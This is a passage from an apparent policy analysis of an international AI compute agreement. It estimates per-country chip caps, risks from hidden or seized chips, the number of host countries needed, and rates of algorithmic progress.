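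The Kimi K3-sized model would need about 150 Gbps between its two sites if they exchanged full 4-bit updates every 24 steps. One channel on a modern fibre can carry more than five times that. The MIRI draft counts separate machines as one cluster if the connection between them is faster than 25 Gbps. At 25 Gbps, sending a full update would take seven and a half minutes, about as long as 150 training steps. The draft's limit on connection speed would therefore slow the exchanges but probably wouldn't prevent joint training.

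### Results from 2025 and 2026

The strongest evidence that a large model can be trained across distant sites comes from a 2025 test by NVIDIA, which divided 3,072 chips between data centres in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. The sites exchanged gradients at every step. Each site first combined the gradients from its own chips, so it had to send only one set over the long link. It sent that set in pieces while other calculations ran. Utilisation fell from 51% to 49%. NVIDIA has since built the technique into its publicly available training software, so a host would not have to develop it.

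Google DeepMind tested DiLoCo, in which chips exchange data less often than in conventional training, on a 12-billion-parameter model with chips in four American regions. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the model trained about as fast as with all the chips in one place, while conventional training over the same links was more than 20 times slower. That comparison overstates DiLoCo's advantage, because nobody reserved extra bandwidth for the conventional run, which a company or a state would do.

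Training can even work over the ordinary internet. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained with computing power from at least 70 participants. Their chips were idle about 70 seconds in each training round, compared with 8.3 minutes for INTELLECT-1, an earlier model about a seventh of the size.

High utilisation doesn't guarantee a good model. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training a small model on three supercomputers with different hardware. When the sites exchanged updates every 1,000 steps, communication took 6% of the time, but the model predicted text noticeably worse than one trained at a single site. The long interval may be part of the reason, since Google DeepMind exchanged each part of its model every 24 steps and found little or no loss in quality in models of up to 9 billion parameters.

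The table also includes two estimates for larger systems. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) simulates a method in which each site exchanges updates with only one other site, and sites with slow connections take fewer steps. Epoch AI designed a network for a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

| Source | Parameters | Sites | Connection | Result |
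|---|---:|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 340 billion | 2, about 1,000 km apart | 21 ms round-trip delay | Over 96% of single-site speed |
| Douillard and colleagues | 12 billion | 8 groups of chips in 4 regions | 2–5 Gbps | About single-site speed |
| *Covenant-72B* | 72 billion | At least 70 participants | Internet | Chips busy 94.5% of the time |
| *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* | Small model | 3 supercomputers | Exchange every 1,000 steps | 6% of time lost; perplexity 34.7 against 28.2 |
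| *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* | 70 billion (simulated) | Several | 10 Gbps, with one link at 2 Gbps | Chips busy over 80% of the time |
| Epoch AI | 72 trillion (estimate) | 23, on a 4,800 km network | 6,000 Tbps | Training at most 5% longer |

*Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.*

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large sites where they can get enough power, because a network of sites has more points of failure and needs more complicated software and more permits. Some companies are linking sites anyway. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, for example, describes data centres in the two places working together on one job. The network in Epoch AI's example would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, so money would not be a serious obstacle for a state.

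### How much a site cap adds against a state

If several sites together train at 96% of the speed of one large site, a country could safely hold 13,400 H100-equivalents across its sites instead of 12,900. It could hold 16,100 at 80% and 25,700 at 50%. Joining equal sites would be pointless only if efficiency fell to 50% with two sites or 10% with ten, because one site would then do just as well alone.

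If utilisation is above about 80%, a site cap makes no practical difference against a state, because the extra allowance would be at most a quarter, while the danger threshold could be wrong by a factor of ten. All the utilisation figures in the table are above 80%. The poor result from the three supercomputers is a reason to doubt DiLoCo at large scale, but a host with good fibre can avoid that loss altogether by exchanging gradients at every step.

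Much of what a host might do also needs little communication between sites. Copies of an existing model can do research separately. In reinforcement learning, most chips may be generating attempts at tasks, which any site can do with its own copy of the model.

Splitting a country's chips among more sites could make a seizure harder to stop. Google DeepMind tested its method by simulating the failure of whole groups of chips, and training continued on the rest. If a host spread its chips evenly over eight sites, a strike on one would remove an eighth of its capacity. Other states would have to disable most of the sites to delay the run much.

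### When someone controls only one site

A site cap is more useful when someone other than the national government seizes the chips. Suppose a country divides its 12,900 H100-equivalents equally among four sites and a mutinous army unit takes one of them. With 3,225 chips, the unit would need 360 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, instead of the 90 days it would take with all 12,900. The unit would also have less time than a state that seized the chips, because the national government would probably try to retake the site and could cut off its electricity.

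An occupying army is more dangerous because the state behind it may have pooled chips of its own. If that state already held its full 12,900 chips and captured a site with 3,225 more, it could reach the threshold in 72 days. A site cap limits how many chips one capture can add, which is a good reason to keep sites small near a contested border. But small sites restrict lawful jobs that need many closely connected chips.

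Site caps are therefore a reasonable addition where a government's control of its territory is in doubt, but they cannot replace a per-country cap.

### Chips outside the pool

The country limit also has to count chips that never entered the pool. These chips, *h*, are probably running already, so the formula counts them in full. It subtracts them from the number of working chips that would reach the threshold at the deadline, then divides by the usable share:

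c = (F / (r × T) − h) / φ

Some of these chips may be legal. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored as long as nobody joins them, but a host that has broken the agreement can join them. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a 90-day deadline, 81 such clusters would use up a country's allowance of 1,290 H100-equivalents.

Other chips may be in places where inspectors cannot go. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and that they may refuse to let anyone track the chips in sensitive military data centres. Smuggled chips may leave no sales record. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in a few large data centres, but a small share can still be enough for a dangerous training run.

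### Why hidden chips are the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems. Governments must stop monitored chips from escaping control, stop anyone from acquiring new chips outside the system, and find existing undeclared chips. For each problem, they look for the threshold at which the available policies stop working, which they call the "enforcement breaking point". As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, a violation needs fewer chips, and some policies fail sooner than others.

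They expect control of declared chips to remain fairly effective under a lower threshold, because monitors check each chip wherever it is. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of factories.

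As sites get smaller, finding hidden chips is the first task to become infeasible. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and gives off as much heat, so it usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. With 100, everything fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

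A test with satellite images showed the same pattern. A detection program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on this one open analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Their estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. A government that wants to hide one can generate its own electricity or put the chips inside a larger building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, in that case, even hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

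Sales records help but leave large gaps. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Just 1% of those would give a host 10,000 chips. Investigators who know who owns a chip may also not know where it is. By September 2026, the database in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, up from the 15% of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

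The MIRI draft's scale is almost the same: sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find sites as small as about 10,000. To find smaller sites, Scher and colleagues rely on national authorities, which can question technicians and demand sales records while international inspectors oversee the search. That should work against companies and private owners, but it works much less well if the government is hiding the chips, because its own authorities would be running the search.

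### What inspections could find

Parshall is more optimistic about detecting small clusters. With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, some 20 times as much as an average American household. Very few commercial buildings use that much power at such a steady rate, so a utility could often identify a cluster from its meter. Utilities have found similar loads before. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the electricity entering its lines with what customers' meters recorded, and cut electricity theft by cannabis growers by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each of those sites used 20 to 40 kilowatts.

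Meters are less useful if the chips are inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, so inspectors would have to visit. Suppose someone in the United States hides about 10,000 H100s in five clusters of 2,048. Each cluster uses 3.3 MW, and Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites are large enough to hide that load. By the same method, about 310 random inspections would have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster. Dividing the chips into 625 clusters of 16 increases the number of possible hiding places to about 235,000. But because there are more clusters to find, about 1,100 inspections would give the same chance of finding one. American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year.

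These numbers assume that inspectors can enter any site, recognise the chips and trust the electricity data. They also leave out sites with independent power supplies. To hide chips, a government could falsify the data or use a military base. The right allowance for hidden chips therefore depends mostly on how much access a country gives inspectors. An allowance of 10,000 chips seems reasonable for a country that keeps inspectors out of large industrial and military sites, while 1,000 might be enough for one that lets them go anywhere at short notice.

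### Subtracting hidden chips from the cap

If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the deadline is 90 days and every seized chip is usable, a country may hold at most about 12,900 H100-equivalents, including any outside the pool. If it could be hiding 10,000, at most about 2,900 pooled H100-equivalents may be on its territory. The table gives the results for other thresholds.

| Chips outside the pool (h) | F = 10^25 | F = 10^26 | F = 10^27 |
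|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,290 | 12,900 | 129,000 |
| 1,000 | 290 | 11,900 | 128,000 |
| 10,000 | None | 2,900 | 119,000 |
| 100,000 | None | None | 29,000 |

*Maximum pooled H100-equivalents per country for T = 90 days and φ = 1. Author's own arithmetic, rounded.*

"None" means that the chips outside the pool could reach the threshold by themselves within 90 days, so no cap on pooled chips would help. The lowest threshold that a cap can enforce depends on how many chips a country could hide. If it could hide 10,000 H100-equivalents, a 90-day cap would stop working at thresholds below about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If inspectors could be sure of finding anything above 1,000, that limit would fall to 7.8 × 10^24. A threshold of 10^25, the highest that a cautious government would use, therefore requires inspectors to find hidden sites about a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably detect.

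A shorter deadline helps here too. If other states could stop a host country within 14 days, 10,000 hidden chips alone would give it less than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

But the formula counts only computation done after the seizure, and nobody monitors the hidden chips before then. A host with 10,000 of them could reach 10^26 FLOP in 116 days without seizing anything. Even 1,000 hidden chips running for a year would complete about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, almost a third of that total. If the host then seized its pooled chips and continued the same run, the safe cap would be about 7,800 H100-equivalents instead of 11,900.

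## How many host countries would be needed

A cap on each country also determines how many countries must take part. If the pool contains *P* H100-equivalents and every host holds as many as the cap allows, the number of hosts is

n = P / c = (P × r × T) / F

P × r × T is the total computation the pool could do before the deadline, so *n* is also the number of dangerous training runs the whole pool could finish in that time. The formula assumes that each host can use every chip it seizes and has no other chips.

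### The size of the world's stock

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips had been sold by the end of 2025. Probably only 12 to 16 million were running by then, because installation takes months, but host countries under an agreement would have to house the rest too.

Koopmanschap and Barten give a very similar number, 20.2 million "chips", by which they almost certainly mean H100-equivalents. Their number comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which measures computing capacity in that unit, and it agrees with Epoch AI's total. They attribute 1.12 million chips to China, which is close to the figure in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* of about 1.16 million H100-equivalents for Chinese companies at the end of 2025. Converting the 20.2 million to H100-equivalents would therefore overstate the total, because it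 would count the higher speed of many newer chips twice.

Epoch AI converts chips by their peak 8-bit speed without sparsity, which matches the useful rate of 10^15 operations per second on which the caps are based. The estimate is still rough. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and it covers only the five largest chip designers. It also doesn't account for chips that have worn out, though these are probably a small part of the total.

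Growth matters more than any of these errors. The stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected it to grow two- to threefold in 2026, to 40–60 million. The calculations below use 20.2 million, so they probably understate the number of hosts needed for today's stock by a factor of two to three.

### Dividing the stock by the caps

| Danger threshold (F) | Hosts if T = 90 days | Hosts if T = 30 days | Hosts if T = 7 days |
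|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^24 FLOP | 157,000 | 52,400 | 12,200 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 15,700 | 5,240 | 1,220 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,570 | 524 | 122 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 157 | 52 | 12 |

*Equal hosts needed for a pool of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Author's own arithmetic, rounded.*

The United Nations has 193 members. With a 90-day deadline, only the highest threshold in the table requires fewer host countries than that, and four fifths of the world's countries would still each have to host an equal share.

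A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would require 1,570 hosts, each with 12,900 H100-equivalents drawing about 13 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, for computing of every kind. There would be too few even if each stood in a different country. If every host might have 10,000 hidden chips, its share of the pool would fall to about 2,900 and the number of hosts needed would rise to about 7,060.

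Ten hosts, a realistic number, could together hold about 129,000 H100-equivalents at the cap for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or 0.6% of the stock. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI alone was using about 100,000 at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The world would therefore have to run all its AI services on little more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2023. Better models and software would let those chips do more, but most current use would have to stop.

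An agreement with a realistic number of hosts therefore needs a much smaller pool, a much shorter deadline or a high threshold. Raising the threshold is the easiest change to write down but the worst to rely on, because a threshold of 10^27 FLOP only works if dangerous training actually takes that much compute.

Shortening the deadline wouldn't be enough on its own either. If 50 equal hosts held the entire stock, each would have 404,000 H100-equivalents and could reach 10^26 FLOP in just under three days. It could reach 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours. Governments might detect a seizure that quickly, but they could hardly agree on a response and carry it out.

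Shrinking the pool is the most dependable of these changes because inspectors can check it. Governments could destroy chips or switch them off under seal, but sealed chips would still count towards a host's cap because the host might restart them after a seizure. Combining measures looks more feasible than relying on any one alone. With a pool of a million H100-equivalents, a 14-day deadline and a threshold of 10^26, 13 hosts would be enough. That pool would be a twentieth of the 2025 stock, and the deadline assumes a well-prepared response, which no group of governments has yet demonstrated.

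### Where the chips are now

AI computing power is now distributed very unequally among countries. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, mainly from customs records, that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same research, puts the American share of new capacity at 78% in the first half of 2026. It adds that China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, because it relies on slower chips. A treaty that counted chips rather than computing power would therefore overstate China's capacity.

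China's true share is uncertain. Chinese companies own about 5.5% of the stock in Epoch AI's ownership data, compared with the 10% in its location data. Smuggled chips, which the ownership data exclude, may explain some of the difference. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries in Epoch AI's data on computing clusters as lower bounds.

Based on the shares by location, about 14.5 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents are in the United States, 2 million are in China and 3.6 million are in all other countries together. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of their chips are outside the United States and would count towards the host country's cap.

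The largest sites far exceed the cap for 10^26 FLOP and 90 days. The table uses estimates that Epoch AI published in June 2026.

| Site | Country | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the 12,900 cap |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Colossus 2 | United States | 1,100,000 (projected for July 2026) | 86 |
| Meta Prometheus | United States | 760,000 | 59 |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 280,000 | 22 |
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | 250,000 (projected for December 2026) | 19 |
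| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | 130,000 | 10 |
| Oracle Batam | Indonesia | 84,000 | 7 |
| Start Campus Sines | Portugal | 32,000 | 2.5 |

*A selection of sites, including all those outside the United States in Epoch AI's list. The last column is the author's own arithmetic.*

Even the Portuguese site, the smallest here, would be too big. The record for the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI projected that the site in the United Arab Emirates would reach 2 million H100-equivalents by 2028. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counts more than 60 very large sites, finished or under construction, including only three in China.

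When Epoch AI made its estimates, its list had sites running in only five countries: the United States, China, Malaysia, Indonesia and Portugal. Many more countries have smaller AI data centres, but an agreement with 50 or 100 hosts would require much new capacity. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), while the United States and China control most of the infrastructure.

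Whether those countries have enough electricity depends on the threshold. A share of 12,900 H100-equivalents would need 13 megawatts, the load of a large factory, which most national grids could supply. At 10^27 FLOP, each share would need about 129 megawatts, more than some small island states use in total. That threshold would bring the number of hosts needed below 193, but it would also rule out some of the 193 countries as hosts. A host would also need cooling, fast network connections and technicians, and other governments would have to trust it with the chips.

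### What caps would ask of the United States and China

If the United States could use all its 14.5 million H100-equivalents for one training run, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than two hours. China would take about 14 hours. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would take the United States 19 hours and China less than six days. Other governments could not plausibly respond fast enough to make either country's present holdings safe.

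The most permissive 90-day cap, set at 10^27 FLOP, would let the United States keep 129,000 H100-equivalents. The United States would have to give up more than 99% of its computing power, and China about 94%. If they sent the surplus abroad instead of destroying it, the other 191 members of the United Nations would have to host an average of 104,000 H100-equivalents each. Under a 10^26 FLOP cap, the United States could keep less than a thousandth of what it has.

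This would also remove an advantage of the MIRI draft, which lets large data centres become monitored facilities in place. Under a cap, Meta would have to remove five sixths of the chips at its Prometheus site even at 10^27 FLOP, and no other American site could have any. American companies could still own the chips and use them remotely, but they would depend on foreign governments to keep the chips running. The US government, which has restricted exports of advanced chips for years, would have to export or scrap nearly all of those in the country.

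China would lose less in absolute terms, and equal caps would end an American lead of about seven to one. The Chinese government might welcome the caps because they would bring parity, which also mattered in 1946. American negotiators would probably see them as giving up their country's main advantage in AI in return for a promise.

For two hosts with nuclear weapons, a deadline of a year is more realistic than one of 90 days. The longer deadline lowers their cap for 10^26 FLOP to about 3,170 H100-equivalents, so the countries with the most chips would have to accept the smallest shares.

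An agreement could instead exempt both powers and cap everyone else. This would be much easier to negotiate, but it would leave 82% of the world's AI computing power outside the caps, on the territory of the two states best able to use it. Such caps could still stop a third country from becoming dangerous, though they would not meet the insufficiency standard for the agreement as a whole.

### Whether more hosts means less risk

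Splitting the pool among more countries leaves each host with less to seize, but it also increases the number of hosts that might attempt a seizure. A simple model shows how these effects compare.

Suppose the pool has already shrunk to 100,000 H100-equivalents, divided equally among the host countries. Each host has a 1% chance of seizing its share in any year, independently of the others, and would then have 90 days to use the chips. The threshold is unknown but equally likely to lie in any order of magnitude from 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP.

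With five hosts, each holds 20,000 H100-equivalents, which can do about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. On a logarithmic scale, that is 55% of the way from 10^24 to 10^28, so a seized share has a 55% chance of being enough for a dangerous run. The chance that at least one host seizes its share during the year is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. Multiplying the two gives a yearly risk of 2.7%.

| Hosts | Share of each | Chance of any seizure in a year | Chance that a share is enough | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
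|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1.0% | 72% | 0.7% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 20,000 | 4.9% | 55% | 2.7% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 2,000 | 39.5% | 30% | 11.8% | 29.6% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 63.4% | 22% | 14.1% | 22.3% |
| 500 | 200 | 99.3% | 5% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

*Author's own model. "Risk" means the chance of at least one seizure large enough for a dangerous training run.*

Going from 5 hosts to 50 makes a seizure eight times as likely but reduces the chance that a share is enough by less than half. Within this range of thresholds, dividing a share by ten always lowers that chance by 25 percentage points, because it rules out one of the four orders of magnitude. The yearly risk peaks at about 14% with around 115 hosts. After that, a seizure somewhere is already likely, so extra hosts add little to its probability, while the shares are approaching the bottom of the range. With 778 hosts, each share would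 be too small even for 10^24 FLOP, and the risk would be zero.

This is consistent with the idea of a cap, under which enough hosts make every seizure harmless, because a cap treats the threshold as known. If governments knew it to be exactly 10^26 FLOP, seven hosts would carry a yearly risk of 6.8% and eight would carry none. When the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range, adding hosts makes the pool safe only if the threshold turns out to be high.

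Over ten years, 50 hosts are still worse than five, but 500 become much better, because the threshold is the same for every host. If 200 chips are too few in the first seizure, they are also too few in the fiftieth. This result assumes that algorithms don't improve and that the agreement survives about five seizures a year. The second assumption is very hard to believe, since other hosts would have little reason to keep complying.

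The size of the pool makes a bigger difference than the number of hosts. If the pool were the whole stock of 20.2 million, each of five hosts would hold enough to meet even the highest threshold, and the yearly risk would be 4.9%. With 50 hosts it would be about 35%, and with 500 about 62%. Spreading a pool that large across more hosts would create more chances for seizure while leaving most of the shares dangerous.

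### If a smaller share is less tempting

The model assigns every host the same 1% chance of a seizure, whether it holds 20,000 chips or 200. A supporter of using many hosts could reasonably object that a government with little to gain is less likely to break a treaty and risk an attack.

For 50 hosts to be as safe as 5 over one year, the chance of a seizure per host would have to fall from 1% to 0.19%, so a share a tenth of the size would have to make a seizure about five times less likely. For 500 hosts, the chance would have to fall to 0.16%. If the chance were proportional to the size of the share, each of the 50 hosts would have a 0.1% chance and the total risk would be 1.5%, lower than with five hosts. If the chance fell only with the square root of the share, the total risk would be 4.4%, higher than with five.

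The objection is strongest for a government that calmly compares its share with the compute it needs. But that government doesn't know how much it needs either, and it may hope that a few thousand chips and a good model will be enough. The number of chips would also matter less to a government acting in a war, after a coup or out of fear of a rival's secret project. And even a small site may hold a strong model worth seizing.

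With five hosts, the parties to an agreement can choose stable countries, but with 50 they must include some they would have preferred to leave out. The average host's chance of seizing its chips could therefore rise with the number of hosts, even if smaller shares are less tempting. Nobody has good evidence on how strong either effect is. It seems unlikely that the chance of seizure would fall in proportion to each host's share, and for a pool of this size 50 hosts are probably a worse choice than five.

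### A few secure sites

The opposite proposal is to put the pool in as few places as possible and protect them well. The MIRI draft's rules on consolidation tend toward this approach. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to cost more when more actors are able to break an agreement, which is a reason to keep the number of hosts low.

Guarding small sites is expensive relative to what they contain. Suppose each site needs four posts staffed day and night, whatever its size. A post takes about five full-time people, allowing for shifts and leave, so a site needs 20. If each costs $100,000 a year, the site costs $2 million. At 2025 prices of about $31,000 per H100, this compares with the value of the chips as follows:

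| H100-equivalents per site | Value of the chips | Yearly guarding cost as a share of that value | Staff needed for the whole stock |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12,900 | $400 million | 0.5% | 31,000 |
| 1,290 | $40 million | 5% | 310,000 |
| 129 | $4 million | 50% | 3.1 million |

*Author's own illustrative assumptions. A large site would probably need more than four posts, but not in proportion to its chips.*

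An industry of this size could afford the guards in the first row. The second row would require a workforce as large as a major army, and the third is completely impractical. None of these guard forces could hold off the host country's soldiers.

The need to prepare for a seizure may limit the number of hosts more tightly than the need to guard the chips. Other governments might manage to test and rehearse a way of stopping the chips at ten hosts, but hardly at 157. With less preparation for each host, the deadline gets longer, so the cap has to fall and the pool needs still more hosts, twice as many if the deadline doubles.

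In the model, a single host gives the lowest yearly risk unless there are several hundred hosts, but its share would be enough for a dangerous run 72% of the time, and it would be far ahead of every other country. The risk is low only because the model assumes a 1% chance of seizure. If that chance were 5%, the yearly risk would be 3.6%. A government holding the whole pool might well be more tempted to seize the chips than one holding a fifth of it.

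The security of a few sites also depends on who hosts them. If the agreement leaves the largest data centres where they are, most of the pool will be in the United States, where other governments are least able to intervene. Smaller countries with no nuclear weapons would be easier to stop, especially those that import much of their electricity. The two leading powers would have to hand their chips to such hosts, which they might do for a pool of 100,000 H100-equivalents but almost certainly not for 20 million.

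## How better algorithms shrink the caps

A cap that is low enough when governments sign an agreement may be too high a year later, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Whenever the danger threshold F falls by some factor, the cap must fall by the same factor. Most estimates of the efficiency factor g, the factor by which F falls each year, lie between 3 and 60. After three years, a cap that falls 60-fold a year is 8,000 times lower than one that falls threefold.

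### What algorithmic progress measures

Suppose a company reaches a certain score on a set of tests with a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train. A year later, another company reaches the same score with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The compute needed has fallen fivefold, so g is 5. The saving could come from a better model design, a better training procedure or better data. Most researchers call all of these improvements algorithmic progress, but Epoch AI prefers "software progress" in *The least understood driver of AI progress* because much of the progress seems to come from data.

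Faster chips don't change the cap, because it is measured in H100-equivalents. Cheaper chips don't change it either, though they make it easier to buy chips outside the pool. Software that keeps chips busier raises the useful rate r but doesn't change F, so estimates of g leave out such software, and governments would have to lower the cap for it separately.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, distinguishes between two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match an existing model. Frontier progress is how much better methods would improve the best models if compute stayed the same. Catch-up progress is easier to measure. It may also be faster, because developers can train a new model on the output of the one they are trying to match, a method called distillation.

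If an agreement works, nobody has trained a dangerous model yet, so a host has none to copy. Catch-up rates may therefore overstate how quickly F falls. But the host could still distil the strongest models on its site, and if those are already nearly dangerous, catch-up progress would get it most of the way to a dangerous model.

### Estimates from 3× to 60× a year

The best-known estimate dates from 2024, when Anson Ho and colleagues fitted an equation to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The equation related each model's prediction error to its size, the amount of training data and the year. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, which people usually round to 3. After an update to the data, the 95% confidence interval for that yearly factor runs from 1.5× to 64×. The equation also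 assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which Epoch AI now calls "clearly false".

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tackled a different problem. Models soon get nearly full marks on any one benchmark, which makes it hard to follow progress for long. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. A model should score about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. They then assumed that

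capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability rises with compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same family share their methods and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

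The result depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only 12 models. If k is low, extra compute explains little of the improvement in models, so the equation attributes more of it to better methods. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family gives 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9×.

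Bengio and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at 3× a year but could not rule out rates from 2× to 6×. At the upper end of current estimates, they say, a given capability could need 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. That range seems too low, because four years at 3× a year already gives a factor of 81, and four years at 6× gives about 1,300.

Scher, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. Scher measured capability with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen levels on the index, Scher took every model that reached the level with less compute than any model before it and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell at a median rate of 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels with better data came to 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×.

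Two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, are an example of such a high rate. They came out about seven and a half months apart, and the later one took roughly a tenth of the compute to train and did better on the tests. At that pace, the compute needed falls about 40× a year.

The method has an upward bias because it uses the lowest compute figure at each level, so a figure that is too low by mistake can set the trend. Such errors pushed an early version of the result to 200×. Even after corrections, individual levels gave rates from 2× to 30,000×, and a critic argued in the online discussion that this spread made the method unreliable. The critic also pointed out that developers of recent models are more likely to have trained them with the benchmarks in mind. Scher replied that leaving out the two models the critic most distrusted still gave 44× and did not change the median.

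Scher and the critic disagreed less than this exchange suggests. After considering other evidence, Scher's overall estimate was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The critic agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress. Scher forecast that the compute needed to match one recent model would fall twentyfold in a year, and the critic forecast a fall of about thirteenfold.

Epoch AI reviewed all these estimates and settled on about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Barnett gives the range as 3× to 60×, where the low end is the 2024 estimate and the high end is Scher's weighted average.

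| Source | Evidence | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2024 study | Hundreds of language models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models on 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| Bengio and colleagues | Review of earlier studies | 3× | 2–6× |
| Scher | Most efficient models, 2023–2025 | 20× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI | Review of earlier studies | 10× | 2–50× |

*The ranges are not equivalent. Some are 95% intervals, some are 80% intervals, and Ho and colleagues' covers the results from three model families.*

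### Why the estimates differ

The 2024 study covered only pre-training, and its data stopped before the first reasoning models. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models matched ordinary models trained with about ten times as much pre-training compute, though they cost more to run. Any estimate for 2023 to 2025 includes that jump. Whether g stays that high depends on researchers finding something comparable every year or two.

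Distillation accounts for some of the rest. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Researchers normally count only the new model's compute, which makes the saving look enormous. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate, while Scher kept them in, reasoning that developers will use existing models to train new ones anyway. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach the teacher's level, but doesn't by itself take a model beyond it.

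Better data may matter more than either. Epoch AI compares GPT-2, released in 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, and it is hard to believe that design changes alone produced a gain that large. Developers have also replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered text and synthetic data, which is text that other models generate. They now spend billions of dollars on data.

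Lower estimates sometimes look more solid than they are because several agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply a halving time of six to eight months. One is the 2024 study, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is calculated from the falling price of running models, which is not the same as the compute needed to train them.

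None of the estimates measures exactly what we need to set a cap. A host would probably start from an existing model, so much of F is post-training compute. Developers publish too little about post-training for anyone to reliably estimate how fast it is improving. Until they publish more, 10× seems a reasonable planning figure for a world without restrictions on research, and 3× looks optimistic.

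### Whether small training runs benefit as much

All these estimates treat g as the same for large and small training runs, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that it differs in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. To find which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold saving that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023, they trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error.

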